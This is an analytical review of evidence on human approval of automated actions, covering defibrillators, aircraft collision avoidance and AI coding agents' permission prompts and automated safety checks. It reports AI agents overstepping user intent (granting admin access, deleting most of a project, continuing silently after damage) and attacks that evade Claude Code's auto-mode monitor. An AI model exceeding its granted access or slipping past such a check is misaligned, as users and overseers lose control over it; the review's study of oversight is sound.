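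Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was testing its own product and published the test in an article announcing that the product would become the default. The article doesn't give the share of harmless commands that auto mode blocked. Without that number the 89% means little, since a check that blocked every command would score 100%. The score also depends on which commands are used in the test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past auto mode, which missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible, but the study gives no evidence that they would review them well by clicking through the usual prompts.

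### Defibrillators with and without a button

Experiments with planted errors measure how well people reject a machine's mistakes, but not what is lost by waiting for their approval when the machine is right. Defibrillators allow a fairly well-controlled comparison of acting with and without approval, because nearly the same device can come with a shock button that the user must press (semi-automatic) or without one (fully automatic).

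Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, randomly assigned 236 first-year medical students at Aachen to use either a semiautomatic or an automatic defibrillator. The students had just started their course, and most had no medical training. Each was tested alone on a manikin, using a practice defibrillator that gave no current, while three physicians watched and recorded the results. Before starting, the students were told only that the patient was unconscious, had stopped breathing and had no circulation. They repeated the test a week later, after a 15-minute lecture on defibrillation in general.

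The students with the button were faster both before and after the lecture. Before it, they took an average of 77.5 seconds to deliver the first shock, against 85.2 seconds for those with the automatic device. Afterwards the times were 55.0 and 59.6 seconds. The maker had programmed the automatic device to shock 21 seconds after it began analysing the heartbeat, while the semi-automatic one was ready after 18. Beckers and colleagues considered this three-second difference too small to explain the gaps, and suspected that the timing and wording of the voice prompts mattered too.

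In the second test, three students with the automatic device failed to deliver any shock. The voice prompts confused them, and they switched the device off while looking for a shock button. They evidently expected to have to approve the shock. These failures and the slowest time of 95 seconds contradict the article's conclusion that everyone gave a shock in under a minute after the lecture.

The difference in speed would save few lives. Beckers and colleagues cite an estimate that survival falls by about 10% for each minute without treatment. If that means ten percentage points a minute, a delay of 4.6 seconds lowers survival by less than one point, and a delay of 7.7 seconds lowers it by a little over one.

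Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008), in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation*, studied a different danger. A shock can hurt anyone touching the patient, and critics of fully automatic devices worried about this because the rescuer doesn't control the timing. The researchers therefore placed a bystander beside the manikin with a hand on its upper arm, randomly assigned 176 untrained people to one device or the other, and used video to check who was touching the manikin when the shock came.

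Rescuers kept clear about equally often with either device. The bystander was clear in 37% of runs with the automatic device and 23% with the semi-automatic one, a difference that could be due to chance. Both people were clear in 34% of runs with the automatic device and 18% with the semi-automatic one, a difference less likely to be due to chance. The semi-automatic device's button was supposed to let the rescuer check that everyone was clear before the shock, but in more than four out of five runs someone was touching the manikin when she pressed it.

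Hosmans and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference: the automatic device gives extra instructions, and rescuers using the semi-automatic one paid less attention to the bystander. Having to press a button may have drawn their attention from the bystander to the machine. The result is not very secure, though, because the study lost 26 of its 176 participants to technical problems and protocol breaches, leaving 68 with the automatic device and 82 with the semi-automatic one. If the people excluded from one group were unusually careful or careless, that could account for some of the difference.

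Older evidence comes from ambulance crews treating real patients. *In-Field Comparison between Fully Automatic and Semi-Automatic Defibrillators* compared emergency medical technicians in neighbouring communities that used different devices. The groups of patients were similar in age, sex, the share whose collapse was witnessed, and the share with ventricular fibrillation, the chaotic heart rhythm that a shock can correct.

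| Measure | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Students' time to first shock, before the lecture | 77.5 s | 85.2 s |
| Students' time to first shock, after the lecture | 55.0 s | 59.6 s |
| Students who delivered a shock safely, before the lecture | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Rescuer and bystander both clear of the manikin | 18% | 34% |
| Ambulance crews' time from placing the leads to the shock | 44.3 s | 16.6 s |
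| Ambulance patients who survived to leave hospital | 0% | 26% |

The delay can't plausibly explain most of the gap in survival, so the survival figures are weaker evidence against the button than they appear. If survival falls by ten percentage points a minute, an extra 27.7 seconds would reduce it by less than five points, but the gap was 26. The rest must have come from chance or from some other difference between the communities, such as the care patients received before or after the shock. The statistical result for survival is also fairly weak for such a wide gap, which suggests there were few patients.

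The students and the ambulance crews produced opposite results on speed. The students used two versions of one product, so the comparison mostly reflects the maker's choice of delay and voice prompts. The ambulance services used semi-automatic devices that were also better at recognising ventricular fibrillation, so their results compare two machines as much as two arrangements for approval. The ambulance crews were also timed from when the leads were in place, while the students' times included opening the device and working out where to stick the pads.

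The results on safety don't really conflict. The students with the automatic device were also slightly safer, although they had no bystander to deal with and nearly all of them kept clear. The bystander made the task hard enough for a difference to appear.

In both manikin experiments the patient always needed the shock, so no rescuer had a good reason to refuse. The results therefore show the side effects of asking for approval, but not whether it achieves its main purpose. An untrained rescuer could hardly judge the heart rhythm herself. Her approval is useful only if she checks whether anyone is touching the patient, which most people in the bystander experiment failed to do.

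### Commands to avoid a collision

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, orders the pilot to climb or descend. Complying is generally safest, and these orders take priority over instructions from air traffic control. Yet Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's Going On Up There?* that pilots in real flights followed only 38% of them promptly and correctly. An obvious remedy is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre while the pilot supervises, ready to switch it off.

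Researchers at Georgia Tech tested an autopilot that could fly collision-avoidance manoeuvres with airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre in 83% of encounters, and most rated the arrangement acceptable, as Olson (2013) reports in *NextGen Collision Avoidance Human Factors Research Program*, a briefing for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Pritchett (2014), in *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?*, reports that they generally disconnected it when the command was confusing or when air traffic control was telling them something else.

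In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully with collision-avoidance commands in 68% of runs, although on average they were in compliance for 96.6% of the time that a command was active. Automatic execution raised the share of full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing climbs", in which the pilot has to climb through the altitude of the aircraft she is trying to avoid. People already find this command hard to accept, which might lead a pilot to switch the autopilot off. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories*, a later paper, argues that as automation takes over routine actions, more depends on how people reason about when to disengage it, and treats that decision as the centre of the pilot's job.

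Automatic execution also caused unexpected problems. Once the danger was over, pilots struggled to remember which autopilot modes they had been using. They also had trouble recalling the speeds and altitudes that air traffic control had assigned, because the automatic manoeuvre had in effect erased them. A pilot who flies the manoeuvre herself may forget these things too, but she at least knows she has left her earlier course. Training was a simpler way to get pilots to comply. After a 45-minute session based on the problems seen in the simulator, they complied significantly more often and made fewer violent manoeuvres.

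Automation makes less difference when pilots are ready for the command. In a NASA experiment reported in *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2023), 12 helicopter pilots flew 120 encounters by hand and 120 with automatic manoeuvres. There were no near-collisions either way. The aircraft came closer than recommended in 65 encounters by hand and 68 with automation. The automation responded within a second, and the pilots took about two. Smith and colleagues caution that the pilots' times are probably the fastest anyone could expect, because they met one conflict after another in otherwise empty skies.

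The pilots switched off the automatic avoidance manoeuvre in eight of the 120 encounters, most often because the ground was getting close. The system had no information about terrain and would have continued the descent. They switched off the automatic return to course more often, in 14 encounters, usually because the autopilot was about to turn back towards the aircraft it had just avoided. These overrides look like good judgement, since the pilots had information that the software lacked. In a crossing climb, by contrast, the pilot's instinct is more likely to be wrong. Allowing overrides therefore helps or harms depending on whether the person or the machine has better information, and a count of overrides doesn't measure that.

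Delay is more serious with drones, because their operators sit at a screen and have to send every instruction by radio. In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern had six licensed pilots fly a simulated drone near Los Angeles while talking to air traffic control. In one condition, the pilots typed a new altitude into the flight plan, and in another they used a quicker altitude control. In a third, a box on the screen proposed the change, with buttons to accept or reject it. The pilot could veto the change, but the drone made it by itself after five seconds without an answer.

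| Arrangement | Commands followed | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Typing a new altitude | 74% | 10.75 s |
| Quick altitude control | 64% | 12.20 s |
| Accept or reject, acting after 5 s | 90% | 3.45 s |

Only the veto met the five-second standard for crewed aircraft. But the experiment did not test a box that waited indefinitely for an answer. Much of the improvement may have come from replacing several steps of data entry with a single click, which a system that needed approval could do equally well. Some pilots also took longer than five seconds to decide, and the drone's automatic action then counted as compliance.

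Kenny and Fern conclude that operators should remain able to override the automation, and cite lower workload under the veto than under full automation. Their figures give little support for this argument. Physical workload differed by only 0.08 on a ten-point scale, and operators rated time pressure higher under the veto. The stronger reason for an override is that operators may notice a danger, as the helicopter pilots did when they saw the ground approaching.

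### Good days and bad days

Each of these experiments tests one machine, but a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, can show whether the same pattern appears across different tasks. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as flying, air traffic control and overseeing industrial processes. The degree was higher when the machine did more of a given function or took on later functions.

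The analysis ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment and calculated how closely performance followed the ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the automation worked, people performed better with more of it (a correlation of 0.51). When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation performed worse (−0.34). Specialists call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. With more automation, people also knew less about what was going on (−0.29), and their workload tended to fall, but not by a statistically significant amount.

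The damage seemed most likely when a machine went from analysing information to selecting an action. A machine that asks for approval has already taken that step, just as a machine that acts by itself has. Requiring a person's approval may therefore not keep her involved enough to learn what she would have learned by working out the answer herself. Other simulator research has also found that pilots knew most about their situation when they were most involved in the decisions.

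In most of these experiments, "failure" meant that the automation stopped and people had to take over. Those experiments didn't test whether people notice when a working machine proposes something wrong. The findings also may not apply to complex systems, which Jamieson and Skraaning regard as different in kind from simple ones. They would rather build up design principles from particular cases than use experimental data to predict performance. Defenders of the lumberjack effect have replied that a process-control simulation offered as evidence against it didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't have shown the trade-off. That reply weakens the counterexample but doesn't show that the effect holds in a control room.

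*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found that people who knew more about their situation performed moderately better. Type of task was more closely related to that knowledge than any other factor examined, which is a reason for caution in applying results from one task to another. Research on partly self-driving cars is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, note that some studies find drivers look away from the road much more when the automation is on, and that studies disagree about whether mental workload differs from that of ordinary driving.

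### Attention, time and the contents of a prompt

The missed errors had different causes and need different remedies. A tester who approves a plainly dangerous command probably hasn't read it properly, so sending her fewer prompts might help. A pilot who overlooks the deleted altitude limits may have read the clearance with care. She could miss the deletion as easily on her first flight of the day as on her last, so she would need a display that drew her attention to it.

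Adding another person may help less than expected. Olson cites research in which a second crew member caught relatively few errors because both pilots had a similar understanding of the aircraft and the situation. The testers and auto mode refused some of the same actions, which suggests a similar problem. A second check is most useful if it draws on different information or fails in different circumstances, as when helicopter pilots could see terrain that the avoidance system could not.

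Olson summarises a review of research on hurried decisions, which found that people under time pressure used less information, gave more weight to whatever seemed most important and tended to fix on one strategy. A hurried approver is therefore likely to judge a proposal by its most prominent information. Five seconds may be enough for a pilot to accept a command to climb, which they have practised and have good reason to trust, but it isn't enough to discover that a flight computer has deleted something. The right answer in collision avoidance is nearly always yes, so designers who copy its short countdown into other products may give approvers too little time.

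When the decision can't wait, an override during the action may be more useful than approval beforehand. The helicopter pilots who rejected a descent mostly did so after it had begun, when the ground looked too close. They might well have approved it at the moment of the command. An override works only for actions slow enough to interrupt.

People may also miss the information they need to refuse, even when it is displayed. In Olson's account, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the flight computer page showing an error still missed it, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. The flight computer can also show only a small part of its data at once, so pilots have to suspect a problem and remember where to look. Another study he describes gave pilots a planning aid that didn't account for where a storm was heading, and they often followed its risky suggestions. A better display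 may not solve the problem. When the Georgia Tech researchers gave pilots new collision-avoidance displays, the pilots looked in different places but complied no more often.

In a recent experiment, the effect of supporting information depended on whether it was right. The 192 participants monitored simulated air traffic with software that highlighted aircraft in conflict, software that resolved the conflicts by itself, or both. At one point the automation failed. Among people who had both kinds of software, those for whom only the resolving software failed noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had the resolving software alone, and fewer of them missed the failure. Those for whom the highlighting failed as well were 15 percentage points more likely to miss the problem than people who had the resolving software alone, because they had come to rely on the highlights to tell them where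 to look.

The same could happen with a permission prompt that includes an explanation of the proposed action. An accurate explanation would help the user spot a bad command. But if the agent misunderstands the task and also writes the explanation, both the command and the explanation are likely to be wrong, and a user who relies on the explanation may do worse than one who reads only the command.

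## What records of systems in use show

Records of machines in everyday use avoid the artificial conditions of an experiment, but they seldom show which of a machine's proposed actions a person should have refused. People also choose their own machines and settings, so it is hard to separate the effect of a setting from the habits of the people who chose it.

Airliners, fighter jets and AI coding agents have all produced useful records. On most airliners, the collision-avoidance system TCAS chooses a maneuver and the pilot has to fly it. In some fighters, Auto GCAS chooses the maneuver and flies it too. A coding agent chooses an action but, until recently, asked for its user's approval by default before taking it.

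### How radar measured pilots' compliance

TCAS commands are mandatory but rare. Drozdowski and Michalski counted one for every 6,567 flight hours in Europe, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years.

The figure of 38% compliance comes from a study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. When TCAS issues a command, the aircraft's transponder also reports it to radar stations on the ground. Eurocontrol collected these reports over 12 months and more than nine million flight hours in the busy airspace of western and central Europe. It then compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the speed TCAS had commanded. The study counted a command as followed if the aircraft had reached the required speed eight seconds later. It left out commands that lasted less than eight seconds.

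Pilots followed 38% of the 1,032 first commands that Eurocontrol could assess. Their response was too weak in 24% of cases and excessive in 4%. In the remaining 34%, the aircraft was moving opposite to the required direction.

Eight seconds is a strict limit. The standard model of a pilot allows five seconds to react, followed by an acceleration of a quarter of g. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) calculate in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* that an aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. A pilot who followed the model exactly would therefore miss the limit by a tenth of a second, and one who was climbing at the time would miss it by more. Radar delays make the limit somewhat less strict, because a command may have begun up to three seconds before the ground station received it.

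The "opposite" label can also make a response seem worse than it was. If TCAS issued a level-off command to a fast-climbing aircraft, the response could count as opposite because the aircraft was still climbing after eight seconds, even if the pilot had already begun to slow the climb. For commands of this type, the opposite share fell from 42% at eight seconds to 14% at 16 seconds, so many of these pilots were evidently responding late rather than defying the command.

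After receiving comments on the first edition, Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method. It counts pilots as following a command if they change their vertical speed as quickly as the standard model expects, even if they haven't yet reached the required speed. It also allows for small errors in the radar data. By this method, pilots followed 55% of commands, and only 1% of responses were opposite to the command.

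| Command | Number | Followed, first method | Followed, second method | No detectable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 30% | 24% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 34% | 23% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 63% | 4% |

The choice of method greatly affects measured compliance with level-off commands, but has much less effect for commands to climb or descend, which pilots followed only about a third of the time at best. Compliance was worst when the aircraft was flying level. Of the 38 level aircraft that TCAS commanded to climb or descend, only two complied under the second method, and 24 showed no detectable response.

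The study did not investigate why pilots ignored commands. Above about 29,000 feet, pilots followed only four of 28 commands to climb, as measured by the first method, although it is harder there to see the other aircraft and judge whether it is safe. This casts doubt on the common belief that pilots ignore commands at low altitude because they can make that judgment by sight. Pilots may have a better reason to hesitate over a level-off command. TCAS often issues one when two aircraft are approaching each other quickly but are both about to level off 1,000 feet apart, as air traffic control intended, so a pilot who knows the plan may see no danger.

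The distances between aircraft give some support to that view. In the closest encounters, pilots who failed to follow level-off commands did not consistently end up nearer to the other aircraft. When the command was to descend, the average vertical gap was 407 feet for pilots who followed it, 295 feet for those who responded too weakly and 60 feet for those who went the wrong way. These averages come from only four, 12 and two encounters respectively, so they suggest that disobeying is dangerous but don't show how dangerous.

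The radar data therefore show that a mandatory command often fails to produce a prompt and correct response. They can't distinguish pilots who decided against the command from those who were startled, slow or too gentle on the controls. The compliance rate also excludes flights on which TCAS could give no commands. In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, 1.4% had no working TCAS and another 0.6% had it in a mode that warns of traffic without telling the pilot what to do.

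FlightGlobal reported that associations of pilots and air traffic controllers called the trend alarming and asked airlines to consider giving TCAS commands more attention in recurrent training. They also reminded pilots that the aircraft they can see may not be the one on the TCAS display.

### When the autopilot carries out the command

An aircraft maker can also automate the manoeuvre. Airbus offers a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot. If the autopilot is on, it flies the manoeuvre under the crew's supervision. If it is off, the pilot still flies, but with guidance on the main display. On an airliner without this function, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand to the vertical speed shown on the instruments.

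When the autopilot is on, it carries out the command unless the pilot stops it. The aircraft therefore complies even if a startled pilot does nothing, which older aircraft would not do. This matters most for the aircraft in level flight whose pilots made no detectable response. The drawback is that a crew with a good reason to refuse, such as a mountain or a third aircraft, must act quickly.

Eurocontrol's figures can't show how well the automatic response works. Michalski and Drozdowski compared families of aircraft and found little difference between them, but they did not separate aircraft with an automatic response from those without one.

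Another Airbus function leads to fewer commands by making the aircraft approach its assigned altitude more gently when there is traffic nearby. Almost two-thirds of the commands in the Eurocontrol study were level-off commands, so preventing unnecessary ones might help as much as getting pilots to obey level-off commands. Pilots would also have better reason to take the remaining commands seriously.

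### A fighter that pulls up by itself

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. They may lose consciousness in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate so much on a target that they don't notice how low they are. The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes, and it entered service on American F-16s in 2014. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up without the pilot's approval, then returns control to the pilot.

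Earlier systems only warned the pilot. A warning is useless to an unconscious pilot and may not get through to one who is disoriented or absorbed in a target. Fighter pilots also often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so early warnings often sounded when the pilot had the situation under control, and pilots learned to discount them. Later warnings would have been more believable but left too little time to respond.

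An automatic system doesn't have to allow for human reaction time, so it can wait until almost any pilot aware of the danger would already have pulled up. Waiting that long makes it much less likely to interrupt a deliberate manoeuvre.

The designers gave the system three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Although preventing collisions is the system's purpose, that rule gives way when it conflicts with the other two. If the system can't rely on its data about the aircraft's position, it should not intervene, because an unnecessary pull-up could itself cause an accident. If preventing a few more crashes would mean interrupting ordinary low flying, it should let the pilot fly. The pilot can also override it. The designers accepted that the system would miss some crashes so that pilots would leave it switched on.

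In 2016, a student pilot training over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft up without requesting approval, which the student could not have given while unconscious. He regained consciousness and flew home.

By 2019, the US Air Force had credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft, and the count has since passed ten pilots. Each save is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, which is fairly safe when the pilot was unconscious but less safe when he was awake and might have pulled up a moment later. The count also leaves out how often the system pulled up unnecessarily and how many aircraft crashed in spite of it, and over how many flying hours, all of which are needed to judge the whole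 arrangement.

The case for acting without approval is unusually strong here, regardless of the count, because the pilot almost never wants to hit the ground, the manoeuvre lasts a few seconds, and there is no time to ask. Few decisions on a computer or in a home meet all three conditions.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission prompts. By August the rate had risen to 97%. Anthropic takes this high rate as a sign that many users click through the prompts without reading them.

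They may well do so, but the approval rate can't show it. The share of prompts that users refuse depends on three quantities:

refusal rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f

An approval rate alone doesn't show how well a user catches bad proposals. Suppose 3% of the proposals one user sees are bad, and she refuses all of those and no others. For a second user, 20% are bad, and she refuses only 15% of those and no good ones. Both users approve 97% of proposals, but the second approves 85% of the bad ones.

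The approval rate also barely reflects the most serious mistakes. If one prompt in 200 is for a dangerous action, a user who refuses every dangerous action will have an approval rate only half a percentage point lower than a user who approves them all, assuming they treat the other 199 prompts alike. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have made fewer bad proposals, or the people who refused most often may have changed their settings and stopped seeing prompts.

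Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic cites this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely than single commands. The figure does show that users are willing to say no, but a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a command does. A developer may reject a safe plan because she wants a simpler design or has thought of another feature, and changing a plan is easy before the work begins. Once she accepts it, most of the commands follow from what she has agreed to, so a careful user would reject far more plans than commands.

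Measuring whether users pay attention requires approval prompts whose right answer is known. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers used such prompts, so it is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

Many users change their settings so that the agent asks for approval less often. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover a programming language's interpreter, which in practice allows almost anything, because the agent can write a program and then run it. 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

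These standing permissions show that a great many people would rather not answer prompts, but not that they understood how much they were allowing. Someone who allows every Python command because she is annoyed by a question about one test may not realise that she has allowed nearly everything else as well.

### How supervision changes with experience

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use its agents, based on millions of interactions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of the agent's work in response to a message), compared with about 5% for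 new users.

People seem to move from approving a machine's actions to supervising it, and to get better at supervising. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, users' trust seems to grow along with a better sense of when to intervene.

The first half of that reading is well supported, but someone who has used the agent 750 times is unlikely to be a typical new user with more practice, because people who disliked or distrusted it probably left long before then. Some of the increase may also come from users who wanted automatic approval from the start but took a while to find the setting.

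It is much less certain that experienced users supervise better. An agent that doesn't have to stop for approval can do more in a single turn, which gives the user more chances to interrupt. Suppose a new user's turns contain five actions and an experienced user's contain 20. Interrupting 5% of the shorter turns means one interruption per 100 actions, while interrupting 9% of the longer ones means one per 222. The experienced user would interrupt more turns but would interrupt less than half as often per action. A user who sees approval prompts also has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action when prompted.

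According to Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, or because they became complacent as it improved. Distinguishing between these explanations would require counting the errors they let through.

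An agent can partly supervise itself by asking questions. As tasks become more complex, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Unlike permission prompts, these questions come when the agent is unsure what the user wants, which is when the user is most likely to know something it doesn't.

### From prompts to an automated check

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default required approval for each file edit and shell command. Users who found this tiresome could switch the checks off, and in March Anthropic added auto mode as a third option. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) describes the first version, which required a team plan and an administrator's approval.

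In auto mode, a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions. The agent can read files, and edit them inside the project, without review. For most other actions, the second model reviews the user's requests and the agent's proposed action. It doesn't see the agent's own explanations, so they can't sway it into a bad decision. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders those. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to go back to the user.

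Anthropic instructs the check to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised unless the user's words cover it. A request to "clean up my branches" (old parallel versions of the code) therefore doesn't permit the agent to delete a batch of them from a shared server. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The check stopped it, but someone hurrying through prompts might have seen a command that mentioned billing access and approved it.

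The March version blocked only 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, which makes the check's score against dangerous commands more meaningful. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and that it suited people who would otherwise have no checks. Outside firms working with Anthropic have since found that the check stops most but not all hostile actions.

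On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it. In late October, Anthropic began extending the new default to most of its Claude apps on those plans. By December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed auto mode as the starting mode for sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code on every plan. Users can still choose manual approval, and some actions bring up a prompt in every mode, including certain deletions of critical files and the use of any tool the user has marked for approval.

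For most purposes, the agent has thus gone from needing the user's approval to working under the user's supervision, with an automated check that can refuse actions on the user's behalf. Anthropic's reasons had also changed since March. The March article compared the check with a careful reviewer and with no review, while the August article compared it with the average user clicking through prompts. Both comparisons are fair, but they support different policies. The August comparison supports a new default for users who click through prompts, though it gives careful reviewers no reason to switch.

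A default mainly affects people who never change it. Beginners who leave the settings alone used to have to approve every edit, and now they approve hardly any. They may be safer if the check catches more than they would have. But they may also learn less about what the agent does, which would leave them less prepared to interrupt it.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that harm the user had requested could be left out.

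Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so a lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean a safer mode. For example, serious harm could occur in 63 of 100,000 manual sessions and 63 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, again including all 63, the rate would be 2.4%. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe although the two were equally dangerous. This could happen if, for example, the agent's blocked attempts in auto mode caused the safety systems to flag many sessions in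 which nothing bad had happened. The bias could also favor manual mode, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged or how many there were altogether.

The sessions may have differed in other ways too. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so its users had chosen it. According to Help Net Security, it ran only on newer models at launch, whereas people approving by hand could have been using older models that were more prone to harmful actions. But auto mode users may have left the agent running for longer, which would give each session more opportunities for harm and make the lower rate more impressive.

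The comparison shows that an agent can do serious unrequested damage even when its user approves its actions. It doesn't show that auto mode reduces damage. To test that, Anthropic could randomly assign half of a group of willing new users to auto mode and half to approving actions themselves, then compare the share of sessions that were harmful. The same experiment could test whether auto mode makes users more productive. Anthropic found that auto mode users on business plans produce about 25% more code submissions, but teams that adopt a new way of working early may have been more productive to begin with.

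### Reports of damaged files

Most evidence from outside the companies that make AI agents comes from people who have suffered a loss. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. About 70% came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The paper excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

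In 158 of the reports, somebody had suffered confirmed harm. The others demonstrated an attack or described a weakness. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent, 29% took considerable effort to repair and 31% was easy to repair. The agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, so a user who relies on the agent to report a problem may find out too late.

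Zhong and colleagues found that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions go ahead without prompts. In 31, a prompt appeared but lacked information the user needed. Six reports involved both. For instance, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine, but it shows only the script's name, and the script can contain any instructions.

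Standing permission also caused trouble when it outlasted the task it was given for. One user switched off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The 80 reports don't show that automatic approval is especially dangerous. They make up 28% of the total, and in mid-2026 a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission checks off. If those figures covered the same products and period, automatic approval would be about as common in accident reports as in ordinary use. They don't, so the two can't be compared directly, but the example shows why interpreting the number of accidents requires knowing the number of uses. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a file they restored in a minute, and they don't report the times an approval prompt prevents an accident.

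The reports are better evidence of how approval fails than of how often it fails. Zhong and colleagues argue that it fails mainly because systems ask users about commands, while users care about effects. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area, shows which files have changed, and makes the changes permanent only if the user agrees. On 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the ordinary arrangement and needed less of the user's attention.

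The user still approves the agent's work, but she does so after it is done and before it takes effect, when she can see what the agent did. The file system still requires her approval before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can take back a leaked password.

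## What users say they want to approve

Usage records show which approval prompts people accepted, but not which ones they wanted to see or how closely they read them. Researchers can ask about both, though the answers depend on people's memory and honesty, the wording of the questions, and who agrees to take part.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents about how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

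Developers who reviewed code carefully were hardly more careful about approving actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Approving an action is a different task from reviewing code, because the user has to predict what the action will do instead of reading a finished change that they can return to later. The action's effects may also never appear in the code.

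Seventy percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. One possible explanation is that these developers watch the agent work instead of studying its requests, but the survey can't test this.

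Approving a familiar, harmless action at a glance is reasonable, so none of these figures is an error rate. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about lists of pre-approved actions. They collected answers in August and September 2026, and 79% of the respondents used Claude Code. On 14 August, Claude Code began approving most actions through an automated check by default, so some respondents may have been counting actions that never produced a prompt.

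### Which actions developers want to decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| More willing to allow read-only access | 98.1% |
| More willing if the agent works in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More willing if the access has clear limits | 81.3% |
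| Less willing to allow deletion of files | 69.2% |
| Less willing if the request doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
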